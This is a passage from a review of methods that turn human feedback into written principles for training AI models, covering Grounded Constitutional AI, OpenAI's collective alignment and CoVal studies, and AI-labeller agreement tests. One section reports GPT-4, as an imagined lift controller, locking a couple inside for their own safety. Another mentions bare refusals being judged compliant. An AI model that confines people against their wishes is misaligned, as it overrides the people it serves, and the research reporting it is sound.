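Their study of groups in PRISM shows how a plausible explanation can fit the labels without being the reason for them. Raters born in one region had ranked Mistral-7b, a small open model, higher than other raters did. The researchers took 30 pairs in which these raters had chosen Mistral's response, and inferred that the group liked concise responses. Because Mistral won every pair by design, any principle that favored Mistral's style would have reproduced the labels, whatever the raters liked about it. Running the method on other people's choices of Mistral would help show whether the preference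 for conciseness was specific to this group.

### One label that fits several principles

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an exchange from HelpSteer2. A user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The other said the assistant was there to help, named the two words it didn't understand and asked for more context. The rater preferred the second.

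At least four principles fit that label:

- Give the more detailed response.
- Name the words that are unclear.
- Tell the user what the assistant is for.
- Don't be dismissive.

The rater's written explanation supports the last principle, describing the first response as a little snarky and the request for English as dismissive. A model that had only the label could easily have inferred the principle about detail instead, since the preferred response is also longer. The choice of principle affects other conversations. If a user asks what time it is in Lisbon, the principle about detail would make the reply longer, while the one about dismissiveness would change almost nothing.

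More labels help only if they include pairs on which the candidate principles disagree. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs the more polite response is also the longer one. Raters care about politeness and not length, but they apply this preference inconsistently and choose the more polite response only 60% of the time. On average, a politeness rule will match 60 labels and a length rule 58. The two rules disagree on only ten pairs, so by chance the length rule will match at least as many labels as the politeness rule 37% of the time.

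With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, that chance falls to about 3%. But if the more polite response is longer in every pair, no number of labels will separate the rules. This could easily happen when most pairs compare the same two models and one of them tends to write longer, more polite responses.

### Adding reasons and general values

Bell and colleagues call their method Grounded Constitutional AI. Along with the labels, it uses raters' written reasons for their choices and people's general written statements about how AI should behave.

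The reasons come from HelpSteer2. A language model turns each rater's explanation into one or more general principles. The method then groups similar principles, has a model summarise the five most central ones in each group, and scores each summary by how well it predicts the labels:

score = labels predicted correctly / (labels to which the principle applies + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to one pair and gets it right scores 1/10, or 0.10. One that applies to 100 pairs and gets 60 right scores 60/109, or 0.55.

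The general statements come from PRISM's opening survey. Bell and colleagues argue that labels rarely reveal principles that models already follow or principles that matter only in rare and dangerous conversations. For example, raters can't reject a response that gives away private information if they never see one.

These statements have no labels to test them against, so the method ranks groups of statements by how close the statements within each group are in meaning, as a rough sign of consensus. That is a poor measure of support, because three people who used nearly the same words could outrank 200 who expressed a shared concern in different ways. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not valid expressions of support, and say that the people affected should discuss and ratify any constitution before a developer uses it.

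To compare the two methods, the researchers used each to produce a ten-principle constitution. The grounded constitution took five principles from each source. They recruited 101 Americans and showed 51 of them both constitutions in full.

| Question | Preferred grounded | Preferred inverse | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
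| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a pluralistic community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The other 50 people rated six principles each, one at a time, and the preference disappeared. The inverse principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution as a whole has qualities that its individual principles do not.

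A simpler explanation is that people noticed what the inverse constitution left out. At least four of its ten principles require detail or elaboration, and none mentions truth, fairness or harm. Someone who reads "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" on its own has little reason to rate it poorly, because the gaps are visible only in the full list. This makes the comparison useful evidence about content validity, because constitutions inferred from labels can omit things people consider essential.

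This result is much weaker evidence for collecting raters' reasons, because the grounded constitution combined them with general statements and Bell and colleagues didn't test a version with the reasons alone. Participants explained their two overall preferences in writing, and all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded constitution. Those themes were more common in the general statements than in the reasons. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of PRISM's statements but only 0.7% of HelpSteer2's reasons. The general statements may therefore have produced most of the grounded constitution's advantage.

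Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. They tagged 37% of the inverse model's responses and 11% of the grounded model's as containing harmful suggestions. A higher rate would be expected for the inverse model because its constitution never mentions harm, but some of the tags are questionable. Given a prompt for a fake news article about Samsung, the inverse model produced a response that described a rumour about a waterproof phone and repeatedly stated that the rumour was false. The researchers still tagged the response as both harmful and misinformation.

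### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The argument for using raters' reasons is that they bring the principles closer to whatever guided the choices. Psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own choices since the 1970s. Wu cites an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they instead cited differences they thought they saw between the stockings.

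In Wu's experiment, raters often defended a response they had rejected. Their explanations for these swapped choices were about as long as those for their actual choices and took about as much time to write. A developer therefore couldn't have used length or timing to find the invented reasons.

Neither experiment shows that raters' reasons are usually false. People choosing among the stockings had no real differences to report, and Wu's participants were explaining a text the page had shown them. The rater in the "flurk" example compared two different responses and could point to words that appeared in only one. To test whether those words mattered, a researcher could remove the phrase about English from the first response and show the pair to new raters. If they chose the first response more often, the phrase had probably influenced the original choice.

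A false reason would mislead a developer who is trying to explain the labels, but it might not mislead one who is looking for principles that people endorse. For example, a person who picks the right-hand response out of habit, and then praises its accuracy, may still sincerely want an assistant to be accurate.

Grounded Constitutional AI scores a principle drawn from reasons by how well it predicts choices. This is the wrong test if people sincerely endorse a principle but failed to act on it when they compared responses, because the principle could then score badly. The Public constitution from Anthropic's study avoids this problem because people voted on its principles directly.

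### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI has used rankings and written reasons to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't have to read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different behaviour. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good response.

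To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four responses according to it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

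The 80% figure measures people's agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the document. OpenAI doesn't report how often the same model agrees with people when it ranks the responses without the Spec. That comparison matters because GPT-4o matched AlpacaEval's labels slightly better without a constitution than with one. If GPT-5 Thinking would also have agreed with people about 80% of the time without the Spec, the figure would be poor evidence that people agree with the document.

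OpenAI then focused on the largest disagreements and tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement and drafted new wording. The Model Spec Ranker ranked the responses again under each draft, and OpenAI kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. This method is similar to Inverse Constitutional AI and has the same weakness, because it keeps any draft that brings the rankings closer, even if participants would dislike the wording or what it permits in other cases.

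In the other version, a researcher read the participants' judgements and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported the intent of each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. OpenAI doesn't expect this version to scale well to many more people.

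OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The reviewers also weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as whether a more permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation. That was reasonable, but it means the adopted changes reflect the company's judgement as well as the public's.

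OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked participants about the final proposals, and that only asking people about a proposed change and its effects would establish whether their judgements of cases support it. Someone might rank an explicit story first in one conversation but oppose a rule permitting such stories after considering the children who might use the same product. Asking the participants again would not have been especially difficult, since 685 of them later returned for another study.

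### CoVal

That later study tested rubrics made from criteria that participants had rated. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a rubric for each prompt. After ranking the four responses, each participant rated six prewritten criteria from −10 (the model should strongly avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

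Language models then cleaned the data. They removed entries such as "+1" and "I like this", along with criteria that were unclear, too subjective or contradictory. One contradictory criterion required a model to be neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Hitzig and colleagues point out that what counted as unclear or too subjective depended partly on the models' own judgments.

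CoVal was released in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that conflict. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four highly rated ones that they judged compatible.

CoVal-core can omit a disagreement that appears in CoVal-full. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in CoVal-full is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both have positive average ratings, but CoVal-core includes neither. A developer who sees only the core rubric wouldn't know that participants had asked for opposite things on religion.

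### How CoVal weights a criterion

In CoVal-full, each criterion counts for

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people have rated, but the effect of each additional rater shrinks. A criterion with an average of +6 from 16 people counts 6 × 2 = 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A write-in that its author alone has rated +9 counts 9 × 1 = 9. Other rules would treat the same two criteria very differently:

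| Weighting rule | Average of +6 from 16 people | +9 from its author alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6 | 9 |
| CoVal's rule | 12 | 9 |
| Sum of all ratings | 96 | 9 |

Under CoVal's rule, one enthusiastic person has three quarters as much influence as 16 people who agree with each other. People also tend to write in things they care about, and nobody who disagrees can lower the average, which gives the write-in an advantage that the formula can't remove. If 15 other people had seen this write-in and rated it 0, its average would have been about 0.56 and its weight about 1.1.

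This could affect the scores considerably. Rubrics in CoVal-full average 15.4 criteria, while each participant saw only six prewritten ones, so write-ins probably make up more than half of a typical rubric. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim their rule is the best, and they released the raw data partly so that others could try alternatives. Showing a sample of the write-ins to other participants would help more than a better formula, because it would reveal how many people share each view.

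### Predicting the crowd and predicting a person

To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Of the participants, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. Each prompt had three responses: the participants' earlier favourite, a rewrite of it that incorporated up to three criteria from the rubric, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

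When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also averaged everyone's rankings of each prompt's responses into a single crowd ranking. CoVal-full matched that ranking on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core on 76%.

Both results can be true because people disagree with the crowd. Suppose 70% of people prefer the crowd's favourite in every pair, and CoVal gives that favourite the higher score in 75% of pairs. It will then predict a randomly chosen person's choice

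0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the time.

The first part covers pairs on which CoVal and the crowd agree. The second covers pairs on which CoVal picks the less popular response, which 30% of people still prefer. Even a rubric that matched the crowd on every pair would predict an individual's choice correctly only 70% of the time. The 75% therefore measures how well CoVal predicts an average, and a large minority may still dislike the responses it scores highest.

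CoVal did worse on the original responses, where CoVal-full matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%. This is surprising, because the people who ranked those responses had also written and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare because the original responses had a wider range of scores. But they also found that CoVal predicts better when scores are further apart, so the wider range should have made the original responses easier to predict.

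The rewriting may explain the difference. Adding criteria to a response raises its score, but probably also makes it longer and more detailed. People may have preferred the extra detail, whichever criteria the researchers added. The general rewrite controls for editing, but not necessarily for length. The earlier figures of around 60% may be a better guide for responses that nobody has rewritten to fit a rubric.

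One of the two versions contains conflicting demands and the other leaves most of them out, yet they predict the crowd's order equally well, and their predictions match on about 90% of pairs. Predictive accuracy therefore can't show which version better represents what people want. The constitutions that Findeis and colleagues inferred had the same problem, although people wrote many of the criteria in these two versions themselves.

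Hitzig and colleagues argue that CoVal lets readers inspect why a crowd preferred a response. A rubric also makes mistakes easier to find. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion in the core rubric requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5's chat model received credit for this, although its response never makes that claim. The response tells the parent to treat everyone with kindness and leaves a blank for the family's own belief. It also received credit for avoiding personal opinions, a criterion that is hard to reconcile with the first.

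## What happens when a model applies the principles

The criterion that GPT-5 was wrongly credited with meeting was clear enough, but it was applied incorrectly. Developers who train on written principles rely on models to apply them far more often than anyone could check. If the resulting labels avoid the faults of human labels, training on principles is a large improvement. But people could still introduce the same faults, because they choose the principles, supply much of the AI labeller's training data and rate the finished assistant.

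### The advantages of a written rule

A constitution needs far fewer human judgements than a set of preference labels, so people can take more care over each one. Raters often spend a minute or two comparing a pair of responses, while people drafting a principle can debate it for weeks and test it on awkward cases. Drafters also don't have to make up preferences about large numbers of routine responses, such as replies to greetings.

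A model also applies the rule without the fatigue that affects human labelers, and it can relabel a whole dataset when the developer rewords the rule. Human labels are harder to update. In Anthropic's 2022 study, the human harm labels still reflected the old instruction after the company had changed its mind about evasive responses.

People can also inspect the rule. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats Anthropic's constitution as a private document, but describes its readable text as one of the main differences from other training methods. Beltoft and colleagues add that people can cite such a text and argue with it.

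OpenAI has published some evidence that rules can fix a fault in human labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters ranking responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers replaced human safety labels with rules that a model checked. The resulting assistant scored 97.1 on a measure that penalises both unsafe responses and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human labels.

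OpenAI's policy defined which requests the assistant should refuse, so the result shows that the assistant learned the developer's rule more exactly, which is the aim of prescriptive labelling. It leaves open whether users would have chosen the same rule.

### How much a general principle leaves to the model

In early work at Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) explored how short a constitution could be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they trained models on a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms.

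This was encouraging for anyone who wants to write a short constitution, but it is less reassuring as a form of measurement, because one sentence can't hold enough information to settle thousands of cases. The model must have supplied most of that information from earlier training.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from AI constitutions, public votes and psychological theories. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, apply each principle to 1,800 pairs of responses from which people had already chosen. On average, the model picked the same response as the person 57.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

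One of the vaguest principles did best on the data about helpfulness. When told only to choose "the response that provides the better answer", the model matched people's choices 68.5% of the time, probably because it already had some idea of what people prefer. A rule against giving financial advice scored 51.3% across all the data, but this doesn't show that the rule is bad, since it is irrelevant to most conversations.

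Developers usually use human preference labels to teach a model what the terms in a principle mean. An AI labeller that learned from raters who rewarded length may therefore reward length when it applies a principle about quality, even though the principle never mentions it. Caputo suggests that training data guide a model as precedent guides a judge. But a judge cites precedents and gives reasons that other judges can examine, whereas nobody can look up the training examples that led a model to call one response more respectful than another. The published text is thus only part of the rule the model applies.

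### One principle and two opposite labels

A parent who plans to homeschool asks an OpenAI model for a science curriculum that avoids evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The model responds with a detailed outline that leaves out both topics. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave other models this exchange and OpenAI's entire Model Spec, and had them judge whether the response complied with the spec.

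The Spec requires factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because the outline contained mainstream science and no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because the outline deliberately omitted well-established theories. Both readings are defensible, since accuracy can apply to each sentence or to the overall picture a student is left with.

Suppose a developer pairs this outline with a second one that adds short units on evolution and climate change, against the parent's wishes. A labeller that reads the principle as o3 did will find both outlines accurate, and may choose the first because it follows the request. A labeller that reads it as Claude did will choose the second, so the same principle can produce opposite labels for the same pair of outlines.

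If the developer uses both labellers equally, their labels cancel out and the best-fitting reward model scores the outlines equally, although each labeller had a clear favourite. If the developer uses only one labeller, every such case gets the same label and the data look perfectly reliable. Human raters would probably have split over the curriculum, and their disagreement would at least have warned the developer that the principle was unclear.

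Zhang and colleagues found that such splits were common. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 5,000 responses. Each pair of models agreed on 68 to 77% of them, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

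The choice of labeller can change a study's conclusion. The researchers looked for scenarios in which all five OpenAI models they tested broke the Model Spec. Among the scenarios where the models' responses differed most, this happened in 9.7% when a majority of the three evaluators had to object, and in 49.4% when one objection was enough. Similarly, OpenAI found that people agreed with its Model Spec Ranker about 80% of the time, but that figure could have been higher or lower with another model as the ranker.

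These figures probably overstate the disagreement on everyday requests, because the researchers had models write scenarios that force a choice between two values. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements they checked to differences in interpretation rather than oversight, but they don't report a count.

Evaluators can also agree on a label that doesn't capture how helpful a response is. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous situation wanted instructions for building self-defence tools. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives. The evaluators judged every response compliant. A developer who trained on compliance alone would reward a bare refusal as much as a helpful one.

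### Disagreement across a whole constitution

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of how far a model can stretch a general rule. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. The prompt described a deadly virus outside, a government order to stay indoors and a couple who wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift for their own safety. It released them later, reasoning that keeping them there would now do more harm than good.

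The researchers then adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required the response to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

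However, unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each model independently departs from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the panel will not be unanimous in half of the conversations, even though any two models will agree in 77% of them.

Rewording the principles may also have increased the disagreement. Anthropic's principles are for choosing between two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." It is hard to say whether advice about a spreadsheet meets that requirement. The 85% figure is therefore a poor estimate of disagreement in Constitutional AI, where the labeller compares responses, and is more relevant to compliance checks like the one on the homeschool curriculum.

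Courts reduce this kind of disagreement with shared rules of interpretation. He and colleagues tried 12 of them as added instructions, including one to read a rule narrowly by its words and another to read it broadly by its purpose. They tested these on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Without any such instruction, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, and usually leaned towards broad readings. Some instructions helped more than others, and only a few reduced disagreement about the rule on humanity's benefit.

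Such an instruction improves reliability, but the developer still has to know which reading is right. Most labellers would probably pass the homeschool curriculum under a narrow reading of accuracy and fail it under a broad one. When a law is unclear, courts can consult records of the legislature's debates, but He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no equivalent. The people who voted in Anthropic's public study approved sentences without explaining how to apply them.

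### Whether trained models follow their principles

A trained assistant may not reflect the principles even if the labels do. Kyrychenko and her co-authors trained a version of Llama-3-8B on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. They gave the same 300 prompts to the model before and after this training, then used a separate copy of Llama-3-8B to judge which response better fitted each principle.

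| Principle | How often the trained model's response fitted better |
|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 62.7% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% |
| Friendly response | 25.7% |
| Humanity first | 24.7% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% |

An average below 50% means that, according to this judge, training on the principles made the model follow them slightly less. The training did make the model safer, raising its score on a benchmark of harmful requests from 49% to 70%. A second model trained on only 15 of the principles averaged almost the same, 45.9%, so the wording of the other 43 seems to have made little difference.

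The trained model mostly did better on principles about avoiding something than on principles about doing something good. In contrast, positively worded principles were better at predicting people's choices. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe such principles as 27% more likely to match a person's choice, but that figure is an increase in the odds, which would raise a 56% match rate to about 62%. Even so, a developer who selects principles because they predict human choices could end up with ones that are harder to train into a model.

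The researchers suggest that models handle clear prohibitions better than abstract ideals, but the training data may be a simpler explanation. All 11,230 training conversations came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the labeller will often choose the cautious response whichever principle it applies. The judge was also a small model that had matched human choices only 57.8% of the time, so some of the low scores may reflect the judge's errors.

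### Rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and rubrics

More recent methods give the AI labeller more detailed instructions. OpenAI's rule-based rewards break a safety policy into short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

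Here p₁ is the probability for the first statement and w₁ is its weight, which is negative if the statement describes something undesirable. The researchers wrote the statements and decided how different kinds of response should rank for each type of request. They also labelled about 500 responses themselves to check the model's estimates. The helpfulness reward still came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

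Models are likely to agree more often about whether a response contains an apology than about whether it is respectful. But narrow statements like the one about apologies cover less, and if the policy omits a kind of harm, no statement will lower the reward for responses that involve it.

*Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues in 2024, describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models on written safety specifications. A model with the specification in its prompt wrote examples that reasoned about which rules applied, and another model, also given the specification, graded them. The reasoning models learned from the best examples until they could reason about the rules without the specification in their prompts. A grading model then supplied rewards during reinforcement learning.

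People wrote the specification, but they didn't have to write or label the example responses. If the model that writes the examples and the model that grades them misinterpret a rule in the same way, there are no human labels to compare against. The assistant's written reasoning may reveal the error if it reflects how the model reached its answer and someone reads it.

Rubric-based reinforcement learning uses a response's score on the prompt's rubric as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write many of the rubrics, guided by reference answers. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations, then used GPT-4.1 to grade responses against them. GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

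That result supports using a model to decide whether a response meets a criterion. It doesn't show that the rubric contains the right criteria or weights them correctly, and other evidence suggests that choosing and weighting criteria is harder. In JudgmentBench, the better and worse documents received the same points on most of the expert-written criteria. In CoVal, participants wanted opposite things from a response about polygyny in Senegal, and perfect agreement about whether the response mentioned Islam would not have resolved that.

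| Method | What people decide | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The principles | Which response fits a principle better |
| Rule-based rewards | The statements and the ideal kind of response | Whether each statement is true |
| Deliberative alignment | The specification | Which rules apply and whether a response follows them |
| Rubric-based training | The criteria and weights, or the reference answers | Whether a response meets each criterion, and sometimes the criteria themselves |

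People still make the value judgements in all four methods, but earlier and less often. A mistake in one principle or weight can therefore affect thousands of labels, whereas a careless rater affects only the labels they assign.

### When a model can replace a rater

Developers usually check an AI labeller by comparing its labels with human ones. An agreement rate of, say, 65% is hard to interpret because people also disagree with each other. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether the AI labeller does about as well as another person would.

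The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, for each item, whether that rater or the model agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts for both. Suppose the model does at least as well as the rater on 78% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 82%. The researcher subtracts a margin from the rater's figure because people cost more. The recommended margin for crowdworkers is 10 points, which lowers the rater's figure to 72%. The model then beats this rater if the sample is large enough to rule out chance. The researcher repeats this for every rater, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

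The recommended margin for experts is 20 points, because their time is more expensive. The test is therefore easiest to pass where human judgements are probably most valuable.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. No model passed on MT-Bench, where people compare two conversations between a user and a chatbot. MT-Bench is the closest of the ten to ordinary preference labelling, although its data came from only three experts.

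The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens with preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human labels for each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and recalculates alpha. By default, the model may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.30, disagreement may rise from 0.70 to 0.77, so alpha may fall to 0.23. If the human alpha is 0.90, it may fall only to 0.89. The model passes if it stays within this limit in at least 95% of the samples.

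The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets, including recent models from Google and OpenAI. With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35.3%). Counting each model's best method raised this to 95 (47.3%), but that figure is somewhat inflated because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass by luck.

The results varied widely between tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the three raters in MultiPref, alpha rose from 0.28 to 0.33, so its choices were closer to the raters' shared view than a typical rater's were. On a dataset about persuasion, the same model lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06.

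Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement among people (alpha) fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets on preferences between AI outputs fell below that level, though MultiPref did not.

A model can also pass overall but match some raters poorly. On a dataset about conversation safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

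The test worked well on one dataset with known answers, in which people identify objects in small photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people were right 94% of the time on this task, so agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right.

### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

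When the majority is often wrong, a labeller can do well on such a test by copying the majority's mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the model that scores perfectly on their measure is one that always predicts the majority vote.

Suppose 100 pairs of responses each have one correct choice. The human majority is right on 80, and the AI labeller matches the majority on 90. If the labeller departs from the majority equally often whether the majority is right or wrong, it is right on

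0.90 × 80 + 0.10 × 20 = 74 pairs.

The developer sees ten disagreements, but the labeller is wrong on 26 pairs, including 18 where it makes the same mistake as the majority. The labeller would be right on only 70 pairs if the majority were right in all ten disagreements, and on 90 if the majority were wrong in all ten. An agreement rate of 90% is therefore compatible with accuracy from 70% to 90%.

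A labeller that was right on all 100 pairs would agree with the majority on only 80, so a developer choosing by agreement would reject it for the one that was right on 74. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with people. Such errors are likely when the labeller learned from similar raters, and detecting them requires an outside source of correct answers.

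Tests of the finished assistant, such as Anthropic's comparisons by crowdworkers, can have the same weakness. If crowdworkers mistake a confident tone for accuracy, they will also make that mistake when they judge an assistant that learned from principles.

### Constitutions written by developers

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. In it, the company explains its reasons for the behaviour it wants and generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do. When priorities conflict, safety and ethics generally come before helpfulness. Anthropic's staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. According to the company, Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

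The explanations give a labeller some of the background that bare principles lack. A model given the reason for a rule may apply it more sensibly in a case its writers didn't foresee. But a document that relies on judgement leaves more decisions to the labeller, and two models could weigh the same reasons differently.

OpenAI's staff likewise write the Model Spec. Both documents state how a company wants its product to behave. They don't measure public opinion, and they don't need to for that purpose. Low agreement among raters is therefore no objection to Anthropic's constitution as a statement of Anthropic's intentions. The company does need evidence that Claude follows the constitution, and readers may still ask whether the intentions are good.

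### Whether principles need justification or measurement

Some philosophers and AI researchers think developers should rely less on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are a poor substitute for values. People form preferences partly from reasons, which a ranking discards. Some values, such as honesty and loyalty to a friend, are also hard to compare on a single scale when they conflict, but a reward that gives every response one number combines them into one score anyway.

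They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, much as people expect a doctor to keep confidences whatever any one patient would prefer. A general assistant should meet standards that the people affected could agree to despite their different interests. Showing that many people currently like a principle is then not enough to justify it, because the justification must be one that those affected could accept.

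This argument is persuasive for many principles in existing constitutions. A rule against revealing one user's private messages to another can be justified without 80% of the vote. If most raters chose responses that leaked gossip, a developer should distrust the ratings before abandoning the rule. For the same reason, better measurement can't settle the homeschool case by itself. A survey could show how many parents want such a curriculum, but someone would still have to decide what an assistant owes the children.

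A developer who claims public backing for its principles is making a factual claim that needs valid evidence. The principles on truthfulness in Anthropic's Public constitution would be reasonable even if nobody had voted for them, but the company can call them the public's principles only if the votes measured what people wanted. If people misunderstood the sentence they were voting on or agreed with everything, their votes aren't valid evidence of public support, even when there is a good argument for the principle.

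Evidence also matters to the theory's own standard, because whoever drafts a constitution has to judge what other people could accept and may mistake a view common among colleagues for one that everyone could share. Asking the people affected can reveal objections that the drafters missed. For example, a committee at an AI company might never have thought of the former prisoners' rule about parole officers. The rule still needs a justification, but the drafters would probably not have found one without asking the people it protects.

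## How to build checks into a collection of human feedback

Suppose a team wants to collect 10,000 comparisons of responses to train an assistant, and to draft 20 principles from what participants write about how the assistant should behave. In the finished dataset, a label that came from a guess or a misread question looks like any other. The team therefore has to plan its checks before collection starts, while it can still arrange to ask people the same question twice.

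### Before the first label

The team should first write down what it wants to measure, specifically enough that someone could disagree. If the question is only "Which response is better?", raters have to decide for themselves what "better" means. "Which response gives the user more accurate and usable information, whatever its tone?" specifies the standard, so a rater who values sympathy can see that the question isn't about sympathy. The instructions should also tell raters whether to apply this standard or give their own view.

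Next, the team should find out how raters interpret the question. In *Are Akpans Trick or Treat* (2022), crowdworkers gave their own criteria for helpfulness before they saw the researchers' definition. This order helps because people who have just read a definition tend to repeat it.

In a cognitive interview, the person thinks aloud while answering. *EmpathiSEr* (2025) used these interviews with six practitioners to test draft questionnaires about empathy in software engineering. The researchers removed questions that most of the practitioners found hard to interpret and rewrote others to cover only one idea each. For preference labels, the interviewer can show the rater two responses, ask them to describe what they are comparing, and then ask what a word such as "usable" means to them.

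If one rater in five misreads the question, six interviews have a 74% chance of including at least one such person, and ten have an 89% chance. A small number of interviews can therefore reveal a misreading, but it is too few to estimate how common the misreading is.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 interviews, but only at the most demanding of their three levels of checking, which is intended for research datasets and high-stakes uses. A few interviews belong in the least demanding level too, because they take only a couple of days and a misread question can spoil every label that follows.

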